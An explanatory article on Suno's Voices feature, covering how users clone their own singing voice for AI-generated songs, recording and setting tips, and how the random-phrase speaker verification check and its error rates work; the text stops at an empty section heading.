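# Suno Voices: singing with your own cloned voice, and how Suno checks that it is yours

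## What Suno Voices is and how it has changed since March 2026

Suno Voices is a feature of Suno, an online service that generates songs with artificial intelligence. Users record or upload their own singing, and Suno generates new songs in a likeness of that voice. Before they can generate songs this way, they must read a random phrase aloud, which Suno compares with the singing. Suno released Voices to paying subscribers on 26 March 2026 and opened a limited version to users of its free plan in August.

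Suno, Inc. is in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and says it was founded in 2022, according to *Suno Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, an entry in the software directory Tools.us.org. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* reports that more than 100 million people have used the service, by the company's count, and that more than 2 million pay for it.

Suno's core is a text-to-song model, a machine-learning system that turns written instructions into a finished recording with singing and instruments. The user types in lyrics and a few words about style, such as "country ballad, acoustic" (the example in *Voices*, Suno's how-to article for the feature), and the model supplies the melody, arrangement and performance. Each request produces two songs and costs 10 credits, the units Suno uses to meter use, according to its *v6 FAQ*. Without Voices, the model generates a singing voice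 to go with the music, and that voice is no particular person's.

Voices is a form of voice cloning, which means generating new speech or singing that resembles a particular person's voice. The user sings once to provide a reference recording. Suno uses it to make a voice profile, a saved voice that the user picks from a list when starting a song. The model then generates the song in that voice, with words and melodies the user may never have sung.

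Suno recommends an a cappella reference recording, meaning a voice with no instruments. It also accepts singing over music, to which it applies stem separation, software that splits a finished recording into parts such as the vocal and the backing music. The spoken-phrase check is a form of speaker verification, in which software decides whether two recordings come from the same person.

### Plans and prices

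Suno sells two subscriptions, Pro and Premier. In June 2026 its plan page, *Start making music for free*, listed Pro at $8 a month and Premier at $24 with annual billing, and Tools.us.org found the same prices there on 5 November. Monthly billing costs more, at $10 for Pro and $30 for Premier, according to *Suno Pricing 2026* (2026) from the price-comparison site Toolradar, last checked on 21 November. Toolradar also tracks four plans, while Suno's June page had three, so Suno may have added a tier.

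Since 3 September, Suno has also capped how many songs subscribers can download, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. Neither subscription had a limit before then. The cap matters to anyone who wants to use songs made with their own voice outside Suno.

| | Free | Pro | Premier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price, paying yearly | $0 | $8 | $24 |
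| Monthly price, paying monthly | $0 | $10 | $30 |
| Credits | 50 a day | 2,500 a month | 10,000 a month |
| Song downloads | none | 20 a month | 60 a month |
| Models since September 2026 | v6-mini | v6, v6-wild, v6-mini | v6, v6-wild, v6-mini |
| Voices, as of August 2026 | limited trial | unlimited | unlimited |

Premier also includes Suno Studio, a music editor that runs in the browser. The free plan carries no right to use songs commercially.

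Even with a subscription, users must be at least 18 and live somewhere Voices is available, according to Suno's *Voices FAQ*. Suno does not list the excluded places there, but says it hopes to expand availability.

### What subscribers could do before

Suno users could sing into the service long before March 2026, but the songs it generated were not in their own voice. According to older entries in *What's New*, Suno's update log, the company first let paying subscribers, and later everyone, upload or record a clip of 6 to 60 seconds and have the model continue it in a chosen genre. Suno then added Covers, which keeps a song's melody but changes its style, and suggested that users try it on a clip of their own singing or humming. A later update raised the maximum upload length to eight minutes for Pro and Premier subscribers.

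In all of these, the upload served as musical guidance. Two months before Voices appeared, Gary Whittaker, who writes guides for Suno users, explained the process in *Can You Use Your Real Voice in Suno AI?* (2026). The model followed the pitch contour, rhythm, timing, phrasing, and energy changes of the uploaded singing, then generated a new singer to perform the result. A user could hum a tune and hear it sung in a polished voice that didn't belong to any real person.

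Personas addressed a different problem, the singer changing from song to song. A Pro or Premier subscriber could save the style, mood and synthetic vocals of a finished Suno song as a Persona and apply it to new songs. The subscriber could keep the Persona private or make it public for other users to build songs on.

Together, the two features sometimes gave the misleading impression that Suno had learned a user's voice. The model occasionally produced a singer who happened to sound like the user, and the user could save that song as a Persona to keep using the similar voice. Whittaker's reading is that these users had instead found a lucky match and reused it. For people who wanted to sing on their own tracks, Whittaker recommended generating an instrumental in Suno, exporting its stems, recording a real vocal over them in audio software, and mixing the two.

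### The v5.5 release

Voices arrived with v5.5, a new version of Suno's song model. Mikey Shulman, Suno's co-founder and chief executive, announced the release on 26 March in a post titled *Suno v5.5* (2026), where he called Voices the feature users had requested most. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v5.5 AI model with voice capture and personalization features* gives the release date as Friday 27 March. But 26 March is better supported, because Suno's release note, *Introducing v5.5* (2026), has the same date as Shulman's post.

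Suno released two other features the same day. Custom Models lets Pro and Premier subscribers create up to three versions of v5.5 tuned to their own style by uploading at least six of their own tracks. My Taste, which is available to all users, learns the genres and moods a person favours and applies them to later songs.

Suno presented Voices as the successor to Personas. *What's New in v5.5* describes two kinds of user: singers, who could try out a new song without setting up a microphone or booking a studio, and people who do not sing, who could hear themselves in a song, perhaps for the first time. The Voices button replaced the Personas button in the menu for making songs. The older kind of Persona remained available in the Voices menu under the name Style Personas, so subscribers found both synthetic singers and their own voice there.

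Shulman said that a voice profile is private, so only the person who made it can generate new songs with it. Shulman also said that Suno planned to add voice sharing "in the future", on the principle that users keep control of what they create, but gave no date.

### Phones and the free plan

Voices worked only on the web for its first four months. In *Your Voice, Reimagined*, a set of recording tips that Suno published on 5 June, Phipps (2026) says the feature is for paid users on the web.

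That changed on 7 August, when Suno brought Voices to its iOS and Android apps and let free users try it. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno brings its voice clone tool to iOS and Android* gives the date and reports that users previously had to set up a voice on a desktop computer. Free users get a limited version before Suno prompts them to upgrade, while Pro and Premier subscribers have unlimited access. Suno did not say in its announcement how many songs the trial allows or which model it uses. In May Suno had told users that only v5.5 supported Voices, but in June its free plan offered only the older v4.5-all. Either free users got some access to v5.5 for the trial or Suno had extended Voices to another model.

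### The v6 models replace v5.5

A month later, on 9 September, Suno replaced the model underneath the feature with three models under the name v6. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) describes v6 itself as precise and predictable, v6-wild as more varied and surprising, and v6-mini as a faster version that is also available to free users. Suno developed the models with music companies including Warner Music Group, and had agreed to retire its earlier models in a November 2025 settlement with Warner, according to *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026).

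Suno has retired v5.5 and earlier models. Songs made with them stay in a user's library, and the user can still play, share, remaster and cover them, but any new version comes from a v6 model. A subscriber who made a song in their own voice with v5.5 in April still has that recording but cannot use v5.5 to make another take.

For Voices this was a bigger change than the move to phones, because Suno had built the feature on v5.5. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, told Axios that the company built v6 from the ground up, with some technical lessons from the earlier models, and trained it on licensed Warner music and Suno user data. Neither Shulman's launch post nor the FAQ Suno published for the changeover mentions Voices.

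### Where Voices stands in December 2026

Suno still offers Voices. In October, its website still linked to Voices among its products. Tools.us.org also includes recording and uploading your own voice in a list of Suno's features, which it compiled from the company's own pages on 23 October, six weeks after the v6 launch. Suno now generates all new songs with v6 models, so songs made with Voices must come from them too. Suno does not state in its launch post or FAQ which of the three models accept a voice profile, or whether the likeness is better or worse than it was under v5.5.

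It is unknown whether voice profiles made before 9 September carried over to v6. In its FAQ, Suno promised owners of Custom Models an automatic upgrade to v6 but made no such promise about voice profiles. The omission may be harmless. A Custom Model is a tuned copy of v5.5, so it needed an upgrade to outlast v5.5, but a voice profile might be little more than the reference recording, which a newer model could use directly. If a profile holds data computed specifically for v5.5, however, Suno would have had to rebuild it or ask the user to start again. Suno does not specify which is the case in its help articles on Voices.

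Subscribers can check their own accounts for old profiles. In the version Suno documented in June, the Add Voice button opens a list of the profiles a user has made. If an old profile is there, one test song is enough to hear whether it still sounds right. Keeping a copy of the reference recording outside Suno is also sensible, in case the profile has to be remade.

Suno may never have officially labeled Voices a beta. It does not call it one in Shulman's launch post, the March release note, the how-to article, the FAQ or the August announcement. It has used the label for other features. It introduced Personas as an "early-access beta", and in October it put "(beta)" in the name of its new Speech feature.

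Suno does not appear to have launched voice sharing. Its *What's New* log had no entry for it as of 23 November. The log does list two other kinds of sharing added in the autumn. Pro and Premier subscribers can now share a workspace, which is a library of songs open only to people they invite, and Premier subscribers can share a Custom Model with collaborators. Neither entry mentions voice profiles. Other people can still end up with a subscriber's voice in their songs by covering or remixing a published song, if its owner allows remixes. They do not get access to the voice profile, so they cannot start a new song with it.

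Speech, which Suno opened to all users on 1 October, generates spoken audio and background music together. Suno has not announced that Speech can use voice profiles, although that would be an obvious use for them. Brody (2026) explains in *Introducing Speech (beta)* that the user types in a text and describes in words the voice and musical style they want. Brody also mentions that Suno's staff gave "ordinary voice notes" dramatic scores while developing the feature, which may mean that Speech can take a recording as input. Brody does not explain whether the result keeps the speaker's own voice or the model reads the words in a new one.

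## Recording a voice and making songs with it

Users set up a voice profile once and can then use it in as many songs as their credits allow. Most of the effort goes into the reference recording. AI Musicpreneur, a website with guides to AI music tools, tested the launch version and concluded that the quality of its voice sample had limited how closely the result matched the original voice.

### Opening Voices and choosing a source

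On the web, users click Add Voice on the Create page, or Try Now if Suno shows that button. Either one opens the list of existing profiles, which has a Create Voice button. In the phone apps, users tap "+ Voice" on the Create screen, according to RouteNote's *Suno brings Voices to its mobile app for iOS and Android*. In AI Musicpreneur's walkthrough of the launch version, the next window is titled "Create a Voice Beta", so Suno called the feature a beta inside the product, though not in its announcements.

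In that version, "+ Voice" sat beside "+ Audio", and the two are easy to confuse. A recording added with "+ Audio" only guides a song sung in another voice, as uploads did before Voices existed. iPhone users can make this mistake without touching either button, because Suno attaches recordings shared from Apple's Voice Memos app to the Create form as audio, according to its update log.

Suno offers three sources for a new profile: a live recording, an uploaded file, or a song already in the user's library.

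Singing straight into the microphone is the quickest way to provide a voice, and it gives Suno a file with one voice and no added effects. The user reads the verification phrase into the same microphone a minute later, so both recordings are made in the same room with the same equipment. However, the user has to perform on the spot with whatever microphone the computer or phone has. Suno also accepts speech, but speech doesn't show how the user holds a long note or reaches a high one.

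A user who uploads a file can record several takes with a better microphone and submit the best one. But existing recordings often have effects, such as reverb, pitch correction or a second layer of the same voice, and these can end up in the profile. Suno's help article does not list the accepted file types.

A library song suits people who have already uploaded their own singing to Suno. They can also start from the song's menu by choosing Create and then Voice, according to Suno's FAQ. The vocal is usually part of a full mix, so Suno has to extract it first. Most library songs are useless for this purpose because the singer is synthetic. A song made with an earlier voice profile does resemble the user's voice, but a new profile based on it would carry over any errors from the first.

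After adding the audio, the user plays it back, trims it and clicks Use Voice. At launch, two pink sliders on the waveform marked the start and end of the clip, and the button stayed inactive until the user ticked a consent box. AI Musicpreneur suggests that users keep the part where they sound most like themselves.

### How long the recording should be

Suno changed its length rules between March and June. The table compares its June guidance with RouteNote's description of the phone apps and with two guides to the launch version, one from AI Musicpreneur and one from the company blog Sonilo.

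| Guidance | Minimum | Maximum | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Musicpreneur, launch version | 30 seconds for uploads, 10 for live recordings | 4 minutes for uploads | 90 seconds to 2 minutes |
| Sonilo, launch version | 30 seconds | – | 45 to 60 seconds |
| Suno's help article, June 2026 | 15 seconds | 4 minutes, from which the user picks the best 2 | – |
| Phipps' tips for Suno, June 2026 | – | – | at least 1 minute |
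| RouteNote, phone apps | 1 minute | – | – |

By June, Suno had halved the minimum length for uploads and slightly raised the one for live recordings, so that both were the same. RouteNote says recordings on phones must last at least a minute, which conflicts with the 15-second minimum in Suno's article. The apps may have a stricter rule, or RouteNote may have presented Suno's advice as a requirement. A 90-second recording satisfies every version of the minimum.

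The minimum length is a poor guide to how much singing gives a good likeness. In 15 seconds a person might sing two lines, probably within a few notes of each other and at one volume. A minute and a half can hold a verse and a chorus, with more vowels and a wider range of pitches and volumes. Phipps also says that a longer recording makes the result better and more consistent across a track. Past two minutes, the extra length only gives the user more singing to choose from.

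### Getting a clean take

Phipps has six tips: find a quiet place, practice first, don't worry about being perfect, record for as long as you can, match the voice to the genre, and have fun. A television in the next room, traffic and even a humming fridge can interfere with the recording, and bathrooms and hallways add echo. For the quiet place, Phipps recommends a room with a thick rug, a parked car or a calm spot outdoors.

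Advice on performance varies. Phipps says that Voices does not need a flawless studio take and that it is better to sing "wrong and strong" than timidly. *HOW TO USE SUNO VOICE (SUNO 5.5 TUTORIAL)* (2026), on the blog Create Make AI Music, warns that sloppy phrasing and low-energy singing make the generated voice less clean. Both favor singing with energy, and a wrong note probably matters less than a mumbled one, since the model supplies the new song's melody. AI Musicpreneur adds that the sample should cover the singer's full range, high and low, and reports that its own quiet sample, which covered a narrow range, produced singing with the same limits.

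### Recordings with backing music

When a file contains music, Suno automatically runs stem separation on it and keeps the vocal. Stem separation software typically uses a neural network trained on songs whose individual parts are available. For each moment and each band of frequencies, the network estimates how much of the sound belongs to the voice, and the software keeps that share.

The estimate is least reliable where a voice and an instrument share the same frequencies, as a singer and a guitar often do. If the network assigns too much of the sound to the voice, some guitar stays in the vocal. If it assigns too little, it removes part of the voice, and the singer sounds hollow or watery. Backing singers are even harder to separate from the lead singer, because they are also voices.

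Echo causes a different problem because it consists of delayed copies of the singer's own voice, so software that isolates voices tends to keep it. The end of one word then overlaps the start of the next. A few seconds of leftover guitar or echo might do little harm, but a cloning system has only this recording to learn the voice from. If a hum or a bathroom echo runs through all of it, the system can reproduce that sound as part of the voice.

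Sonilo found that Suno could only sometimes isolate a voice from a mixed recording. Sonilo suggests first running the file through a separate tool, such as the free audio editor Audacity, but prefers a fresh a cappella recording, which takes about five minutes. Suno has since improved its stem tool. Its Split from Mix option produces one file with the chosen voice or instrument and another with everything else, so users can listen to the isolated vocal before making a profile from it. Suno does not say whether Voices uses the improved separation.

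### The phrase and the profile

Suno then shows the verification phrase, and the user reads it aloud. Create Make AI Music says one of the main causes of trouble is reading the phrase in a different voice from the one in the sample. For example, a high, breathy singing sample is harder to match with a phrase read in a low mutter.

Users then reach a profile form, where the first question is about singing skill. At launch it had four answers: beginner ("Still finding my voice"), intermediate ("I can carry a tune"), advanced ("People notice") and professional ("It's what I do"). AI Musicpreneur believes the answer helps Suno calibrate the vocal, but Suno describes it only as an optional rating and mentions no effect on the songs. Users can also add a name, a picture, style tags and a description.

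A descriptive name is useful to anyone who plans to make more than one profile. One person can save a soft ballad voice and a loud rock voice as separate entries in the list, which gives the model a closer example for each kind of song.

### Settings for the song

After the user saves the profile, Suno loads it into the Create form. The user pastes in lyrics, describes a style, adds a title, checks the model and clicks Create.

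Subscribers first choose one of the three v6 models. v6 itself is the best for a first test, because v6-wild is designed to vary more, which would make it harder to tell whether a poor likeness came from the recording.

Audio Influence, a slider from 0 to 100, is the most important setting for likeness. Suno recommends setting it "fairly high" and raising it if the singer does not sound right. AI Musicpreneur starts at 80 to 85 and reports that the voice becomes less recognizable below 50. A very high setting could leave the model less room to adapt the voice to the song.

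The same slider works differently in Covers, where a setting of about 80% preserves the original song's melody and structure, according to Jack Righteous' *How to Change Voices in Suno (and Use Your Own)*, from the website that also publishes Whittaker's guide. Audio Influence tips from Covers tutorials therefore may not apply to a voice profile.

The style description should suit the recording. Create Make AI Music considers a mismatch the biggest cause of disappointing results, because Suno has trouble adapting a soft, airy sample to a song that needs punch and drive. If the sample was quiet, AI Musicpreneur recommends writing "soft, moody, breathy vocals" into the style description. Phipps agrees that an intimate folk voice can work poorly in an energetic pop track, but encourages people to try a death metal ballad or a bossa nova. It makes sense to start with a close match to learn whether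 the profile works, and to experiment afterwards.

Two newer settings may help, though Suno's descriptions of them don't mention voice profiles. The Variety slider makes results more diverse by rewriting the user's style description, so it can undo a careful match between voice and genre. Setting it to 0 leaves the description unchanged. Max Mode uses extra credits, and Suno recommends it for songs longer than two minutes and for keeping vocals consistent through a track.

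A Pro subscriber's monthly credits cover 250 requests, or 500 songs. AI Musicpreneur lists 4 credits per creation with Voices during the beta, below the usual 10, so Suno may have offered a launch discount. Someone testing a voice will rarely run out of credits, but Pro's monthly download cap is much tighter, so it is better to compare versions inside Suno and download only the one worth keeping.

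### How a model can sing in a particular voice

Software can partly separate a singing voice into words, melody and timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different on the same note. Two people singing the A above middle C both produce sound at 440 vibrations a second and at multiples of that, such as 880 and 1,320. Each singer's throat and mouth strengthen some of these frequencies and weaken others, and the resulting pattern is a large part of what makes the voice recognizable.

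One way to clone a singer is singing voice conversion, which starts from a finished performance and replaces the person singing it. The software extracts three things:

- the words and their timing, from the original performance
- the pitch at each moment, also from the original performance
- the timbre, from a recording of the new singer

A neural network called a decoder then builds new audio from all three. To train it, developers take a recording of one singer, extract the words and pitch, take the timbre from a different passage by the same singer, and have the network reconstruct the original recording. After training on many singers, the network can often reproduce a new singer's voice from a short sample without further training. A common fault is that traces of the original singer remain in the extracted words or pitch, so the result sounds like a blend of two people.

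Suno users were already doing this manually with a second service. In the method Jack Righteous describes, they extract the vocal from a Suno song for 50 credits, upload it to the voice-conversion service Kits.AI, and supply 5 to 10 minutes of their own audio. According to AI Musicpreneur, Kits.AI requires 10 to 30 minutes of a cappella singing. Services that train a separate model for each singer generally need this much. Newer systems can work from a few seconds of audio, according to Binghamton University's *Deepfake songs are exploding. This tool shuts them down* (2026).

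In the other main approach, the song generator receives the reference recording along with the lyrics and style, and produces the vocal in that voice from the start instead of replacing an original singer's voice. The developers can supply the voice in two forms. One is a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that a separate network computes from a recording, so that recordings of one person get similar numbers. The other is the recording itself, converted into a sequence of codes that the model continues in the same voice to make the new song. An embedding is compact but loses detail, while the full sequence can preserve both the singer's vibrato and phrasing and any noise in the room.

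Developers can also let users control how strongly the reference affects the result. In one widely used method, the model makes two predictions at each step, one without the reference (*a*) and one with it (*b*), and combines them:

*result = a + w × (b − a)*

Here *w* is the strength. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.6, a strength of 0.5 gives 0.4, and a strength of 1 gives 0.6. A strength of 1.5 gives 0.8, which is beyond what the model predicted from the reference, so very strong settings can sound exaggerated or distorted.

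Suno has not published its method, but the evidence favors the second approach, in which the generator receives the voice directly. Voices worked only with v5.5, whereas a converter that runs after the song is finished could in principle process any model's output. In AI Musicpreneur's test, a quiet sample also produced quiet singing. Pure conversion would have changed mainly the timbre, because it takes the delivery from the performance being converted. Neither clue is conclusive, since Suno could have limited Voices to v5.5 for commercial reasons and the test involved one sample. Suno may also have changed the method for v6.

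Some guides deny that Voices is cloning. The podcast AI Music Revolution describes the sample as an influence on how Suno sings, and AI Musicpreneur makes a similar distinction because users cannot export a voice and use it elsewhere. But a system that stores an embedding and applies it to every new song produces a cloned voice, whether or not the user can download the embedding.

### Common problems

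Most failures come from the recording or a setting, and you can often tell which from the sound of the result. Suno and the guides describe several of the problems below. The explanations for hollow voices and weak choruses are inferences from how separation and cloning work.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger sings the song | The user added the recording as audio, or did not select a profile | Select the profile under Voices |
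| The likeness is faint | Audio Influence is low, or the sample is short or quiet | Raise the slider to 80–85, then record a longer sample |
| The verse sounds right but the chorus does not | The sample has no loud or high singing | Record a verse and a chorus, or make a second profile |
| The voice is hollow or watery | Stem separation removed part of the vocal | Record a cappella |
| Every song has the same hum or echo | The room is in the recording | Record again in a car or a furnished room |
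| Suno rejects the spoken phrase | Background noise, quiet speech, or a different voice from the sample | Read clearly in a quiet place, in a voice close to the singing |
| The genre drifts from the description | The Variety slider is rewriting it | Set Variety to 0 |
| The voice changes during a long song | The model is not keeping the vocal consistent | Try Max Mode |
| The option to record or upload is missing | Voices is unavailable in the user's location | Wait for Suno to expand availability |

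It helps to change one thing at a time. A user who records again, raises the slider and switches genre at once may get a better song but will not know which change helped. The slider is the easiest to test first, because it takes one request and leaves the profile unchanged.

### From a 90-second phone recording to a song

Suppose a Pro subscriber has written a folk song and wants to hear it in their own voice. They sit in a parked car with the engine off and run through the song once. Then they use their phone to record a quiet verse and a louder, higher chorus without accompaniment. The recording lasts 90 seconds.

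They open Suno in a browser, click Add Voice and then Create Voice, and upload the file. It is shorter than two minutes, so they could keep all of it, but a jacket rustles in the first four seconds, so they trim those off. They play back the remaining 86 seconds. The voice is clear and there is no music to remove, so they click Use Voice.

Suno shows the phrase. The user reads it at a normal volume in their natural voice, and the check passes. They rate themselves intermediate, name the profile "Folk, soft to loud", confirm that they have the rights to the voice, and save.

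They paste the lyrics into the Create form, describe the style as "folk ballad, acoustic guitar, warm vocals", and select v6. They set Audio Influence to 85 and Variety to 0. Clicking Create once produces two songs and uses 10 of their 2,500 credits.

Users can expect a recognizable voice rather than an exact copy. AI Musicpreneur tested v5.5 with a sample of the same length and the same slider setting, and judged the resemblance at about 70%. Tone, vibrato and some of the falsetto came through. That figure is one tester's impression, and v6 may do better or worse.

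In this example, the first song sounds a lot like the subscriber but has a dull arrangement, and the second has a better arrangement but sounds less like them. The subscriber leaves the slider alone, adds "fingerpicked guitar, slow build" to the style, and makes two more requests. They now have six songs and have spent 30 credits. The fifth song has the voice and arrangement they wanted, but one word in the chorus is wrong. With v6 they can ask to change only that word, then check that the new word still sounds like them.

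If none of the six songs had been close enough, more requests with the same recording would probably not have helped much, and a new sample would have been the better next step. Whittaker still recommends that anyone who needs their exact vocal on a song record it separately, and warns against spending credits to get a perfect match. This subscriber is satisfied with the fifth song and downloads it, which leaves 19 downloads for the month.

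## How the verification step works

When a user reads the verification phrase aloud, Suno checks that they said the words on the screen and that the speaker is the person singing in the reference recording. Suno says this protects against unauthorized use of other people's voices, such as those of collaborators, creative partners and public figures.

Suno has not published which models it uses, what score a user needs to pass, or how often the checks are wrong. The usual techniques are speech recognition for the words and speaker embeddings for the voice, and Suno probably uses some version of both.

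### Checking the words

Speech recognition software turns the recording into text. It cuts the audio into short overlapping slices, often 25 milliseconds long, and measures how much energy each slice has at different frequencies. A neural network then computes the most likely sequence of words.

Next, the software compares that text with the phrase. A common measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the phrase. *Suno Voice Get Verification Phrase API*, a documentation page from an unofficial service that connects other software to Suno, gives the sample phrase "Harmonies fill the air with joyful melodies tonight". If a user reads this correctly but the software writes "melody" instead of "melodies", one of the eight words is wrong, so the word error rate is 12.5%.

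Accents and background noise often cause mistakes like this. If Suno required a perfect transcript, it would refuse many people who had read the phrase correctly. Allowing one or two wrong words would avoid most of those refusals and still catch a recording of something else, because nearly every word would differ from the phrase.

### Why the phrase is random

The phrase is random so that nobody can pass with an old recording. Suppose someone uploads a famous singer's vocal, then plays an interview with the singer into the microphone. The voice may well match, but the word check fails because the singer never said "Harmonies fill the air with joyful melodies tonight" in the interview. If the impostor reads the phrase in their own voice, the voice check fails. To pass both checks, the impostor needs the singer's voice saying those exact words, which is why synthetic speech is a threat to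 this kind of check.

*Verify Voice Phrases (deprecated)* describes a voice check from Ping Identity, a company that sells identity checks. The service compared a user's voice with a stored sample but did not evaluate what the user said, so it worked in any language. Such a comparison alone cannot distinguish a live reading from an old recording of the same person.

A random phrase works best if it expires quickly, because an impostor then has little time to prepare a fake. api.box, another unofficial service, tells developers in *Suno Voice Regenerate Verification Phrase* to request a new phrase when the last one failed or expired. This suggests that Suno's phrases expire and that users get more than one try.

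### Comparing the voices

A speaker embedding comes from a neural network that developers first train to name the speaker in each of many recordings. To do this well, the network has to pick out features of a voice that stay the same whatever the person is saying. One of its layers averages over the whole clip, so the network can turn a clip of any length into a list with the same number of values. After training, the developers drop the final naming step and use this list as the embedding. In x-vector, a 2018 design that many later studies use for comparison, the list has 512 numbers. The network can also compute an embedding for someone who was not in its training data, which is essential for a service with new users every day.

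A reference recording is much longer than the phrase. Software can split it into chunks, compute an embedding for each and average the embeddings. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) used this method for long clips in a comparison of 18 speaker verification systems.

The system now has one embedding for the singing, *A*, and one for the phrase, *B*. The usual score is their cosine similarity, which *Zero-Shot Multi-Speaker Text-To-Speech with State-of-the-art Neural Speaker Embeddings* (2019) gives as:

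*similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)*

The software computes *A · B* by multiplying each number in *A* by the number in the same position in *B*, then adding up the results. *‖A‖* is the length of *A*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means more similar voices.

This example uses invented embeddings of three numbers each. If the singing gives (2, 1, 2) and the phrase gives (1, 2, 2), then *A · B* is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Both embeddings have a length of 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. If someone else's reading of the phrase gives (2, −2, 1), which also has a length of 3, then *A · B* is 4 − 2 + 2 = 4 and the similarity is 4/9, or 0.44. With a threshold of 0.6, the first reader would pass and the second would not.

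### Thresholds and errors

Two recordings of one person never get identical embeddings, because microphones, moods and colds all change the sound. Some pairs from the same person therefore score lower than some pairs from different people, so no threshold can separate the two groups completely. The Decoder's *Suno 5.5 lets users sing their own AI-generated songs* says that the phrase ensures that only the user's own voice is used, but no threshold can guarantee that.

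The false rejection rate is the share of same-person pairs that the system rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the share of different-person pairs that it accepts. Raising the threshold increases false rejections and reduces false acceptances. Researchers compare systems by their equal error rate, which is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal, but a service can choose any threshold.

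Guessing at random gives an equal error rate of 50%. A system that recognized only whether a voice was male or female could get 33%, according to *Disjoint Mapping Network for Cross-modal Matching of Voices and Faces* (2018). It could refuse every mixed-gender pair and pass two-thirds of the same-gender pairs at random. It would then wrongly refuse a third of the same-person pairs. It would also wrongly pass about a third of the different-person pairs, because about half of them have the same gender and it would pass two-thirds of those.

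Even if Suno published its threshold, the number would mean little unless readers also knew which model Suno uses. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) compares two models on the same recordings. To target a 2% false acceptance rate, one model needed a threshold of 0.4752 and the other needed 0.6131.

The table shows the effect of changing a threshold. All the rates are invented, as is the assumption that 100,000 honest users and 1,000 impostors each try once.

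| Threshold | False rejection | False acceptance | Honest users refused | Impostors passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 1% | 4% | 1,000 | 40 |
| Middle | 3% | 1% | 3,000 | 10 |
| Stricter | 8% | 0.2% | 8,000 | 2 |

The stricter threshold stops eight more impostors than the middle one but also rejects 5,000 more honest users. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an impostor can do and how easily an honest user can try again.

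At the middle threshold, the system refuses 990 impostors and 3,000 honest users, so about three in four refusals are mistakes. This happens because honest users greatly outnumber impostors. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that someone has done anything wrong.

Retries also help impostors. If each try had a 1% chance of success and the tries were independent, three tries would let through about 3% of impostors, or around 30 of the 1,000 instead of 10. In practice the tries are not independent, since an impostor who sounds nothing like the singer will keep failing, so the number would probably be between 10 and 30.

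### Why singing is hard to match with speech

Suno compares speech with singing, whereas most speaker verification compares speech with speech. People deliberately change how their voices sound when they sing. Chowdhury, Cozzo and Ross (2020) point out in *JukeBox* that this makes recordings of the same person less alike and recordings of different people more alike.

Pitch is probably the biggest problem. A man who talks at around 110 vibrations a second might sing a chorus at 330. According to *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (2025), embeddings mainly capture average pitch and voice quality, such as how rough or breathy a voice is, and miss habits like speaking rate. Singing changes the features they capture. *Why Did the x-Vector System Miss a Target Speaker?* (2020) identifies a difference in pitch between two recordings as a key reason a system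 gives the true speaker a low score.

A sung line may also stay on one vowel for seconds, while a spoken sentence moves quickly through many sounds. Because an embedding averages over the clip, a few long vowels can dominate the result. Singers tend to open their mouths wider on high notes, which changes the vowels, and many add vibrato, a regular wobble in pitch that ordinary speech does not have.

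Finally, people often sing more loudly than they read a sentence off a screen, and a louder voice has relatively more energy at high frequencies. Changes in delivery raise error rates even when both clips are speech. *InterBias-SV* (2026) reports tests of 12 models on emotional speech. The average equal error rate was 8.3% when both clips were neutral and 20.0% when one was neutral and the other sad.

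Some of what identifies a person's voice survives the change from speech to singing. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026), a classifier trained on speech scored 23.7% on singing, low but above chance. The paper traces the surviving information mainly to how the throat and mouth shape the sound, rather than to pitch alone. But people who sound alike when they sing don't necessarily sound alike when they talk. *JVS-MuSiC* (2020), a collection of Japanese singing, compares the two kinds of similarity for 784 pairs of people and finds only a weak correlation.

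### Error rates in published experiments

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran the large experiment closest to Suno's situation in *CN-Celeb*. They collected recordings of 3,000 Chinese celebrities from online media in 11 genres, including singing, interviews and speeches, and tested an x-vector system on every combination of genres. When the reference recording was singing, the equal error rate was 21.86% for speeches and 28.87% for interviews.

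Mao, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Short-time speaker verification with different speaking style utterances*, ran a smaller and more controlled experiment. They had 46 students read, sing and hum short everyday phrases into a laptop microphone in a quiet room. Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The systems' error rates on the clean clips were under 1% within each style, so the researchers added background noise to make the test harder.

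The table gives equal error rates for x-vector systems in these two experiments and for a different neural network on JukeBox, a collection of songs by 936 singers. The figures from Mao and colleagues are for noisy clips with different words.

| Experiment | Speech with speech | Singing as reference, speech as test | Singing with singing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 3.21% | 21.86% | 20.86% |
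| Mao and colleagues | 16.8% | 20.6% | 17.4% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | 4.09% | – | 26.48% |

At an error rate of 21.86%, Suno would refuse 21,860 of 100,000 honest users and accept about 219 of 1,000 impostors. Few people would put up with that, so Suno presumably has a better system, easier recordings, or a looser threshold that lets most honest users through.

Recordings from Suno users who sing live are quite likely easier to match than the celebrity clips, because these users make both recordings in one sitting, while the celebrity clips came from many sources. Singing in those clips was almost as hard to match with other singing as with speech, which suggests that variation among the songs, and not just the switch to speech, caused much of the error. But the switch does matter, because when Mao and colleagues used the same words in both clips, the error rate fell to 3.9% for two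 readings but stayed at 20.7% for singing against reading.

Equal error rates can also hide poor performance at a strict threshold. When Chowdhury and colleagues set their system to accept only 1% of different-person pairs, it accepted 91% of same-person pairs in speech but only 25% in songs.

These experiments are six years old, and newer models are far better at ordinary speech. Shangguan and colleagues mention a system with an equal error rate of 0.14% on a standard test of celebrity speech. But in their own tests, published in October 2026, leading systems had rates of about 26% to 27% when the two clips came from different CN-Celeb genres. A model trained on Chinese speech did better, at 16.9%, so part of the problem may be language. The test mixes singing with other genres, but it shows that progress on ordinary speech has not carried over to large changes in style.

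### Whether training on singing helps

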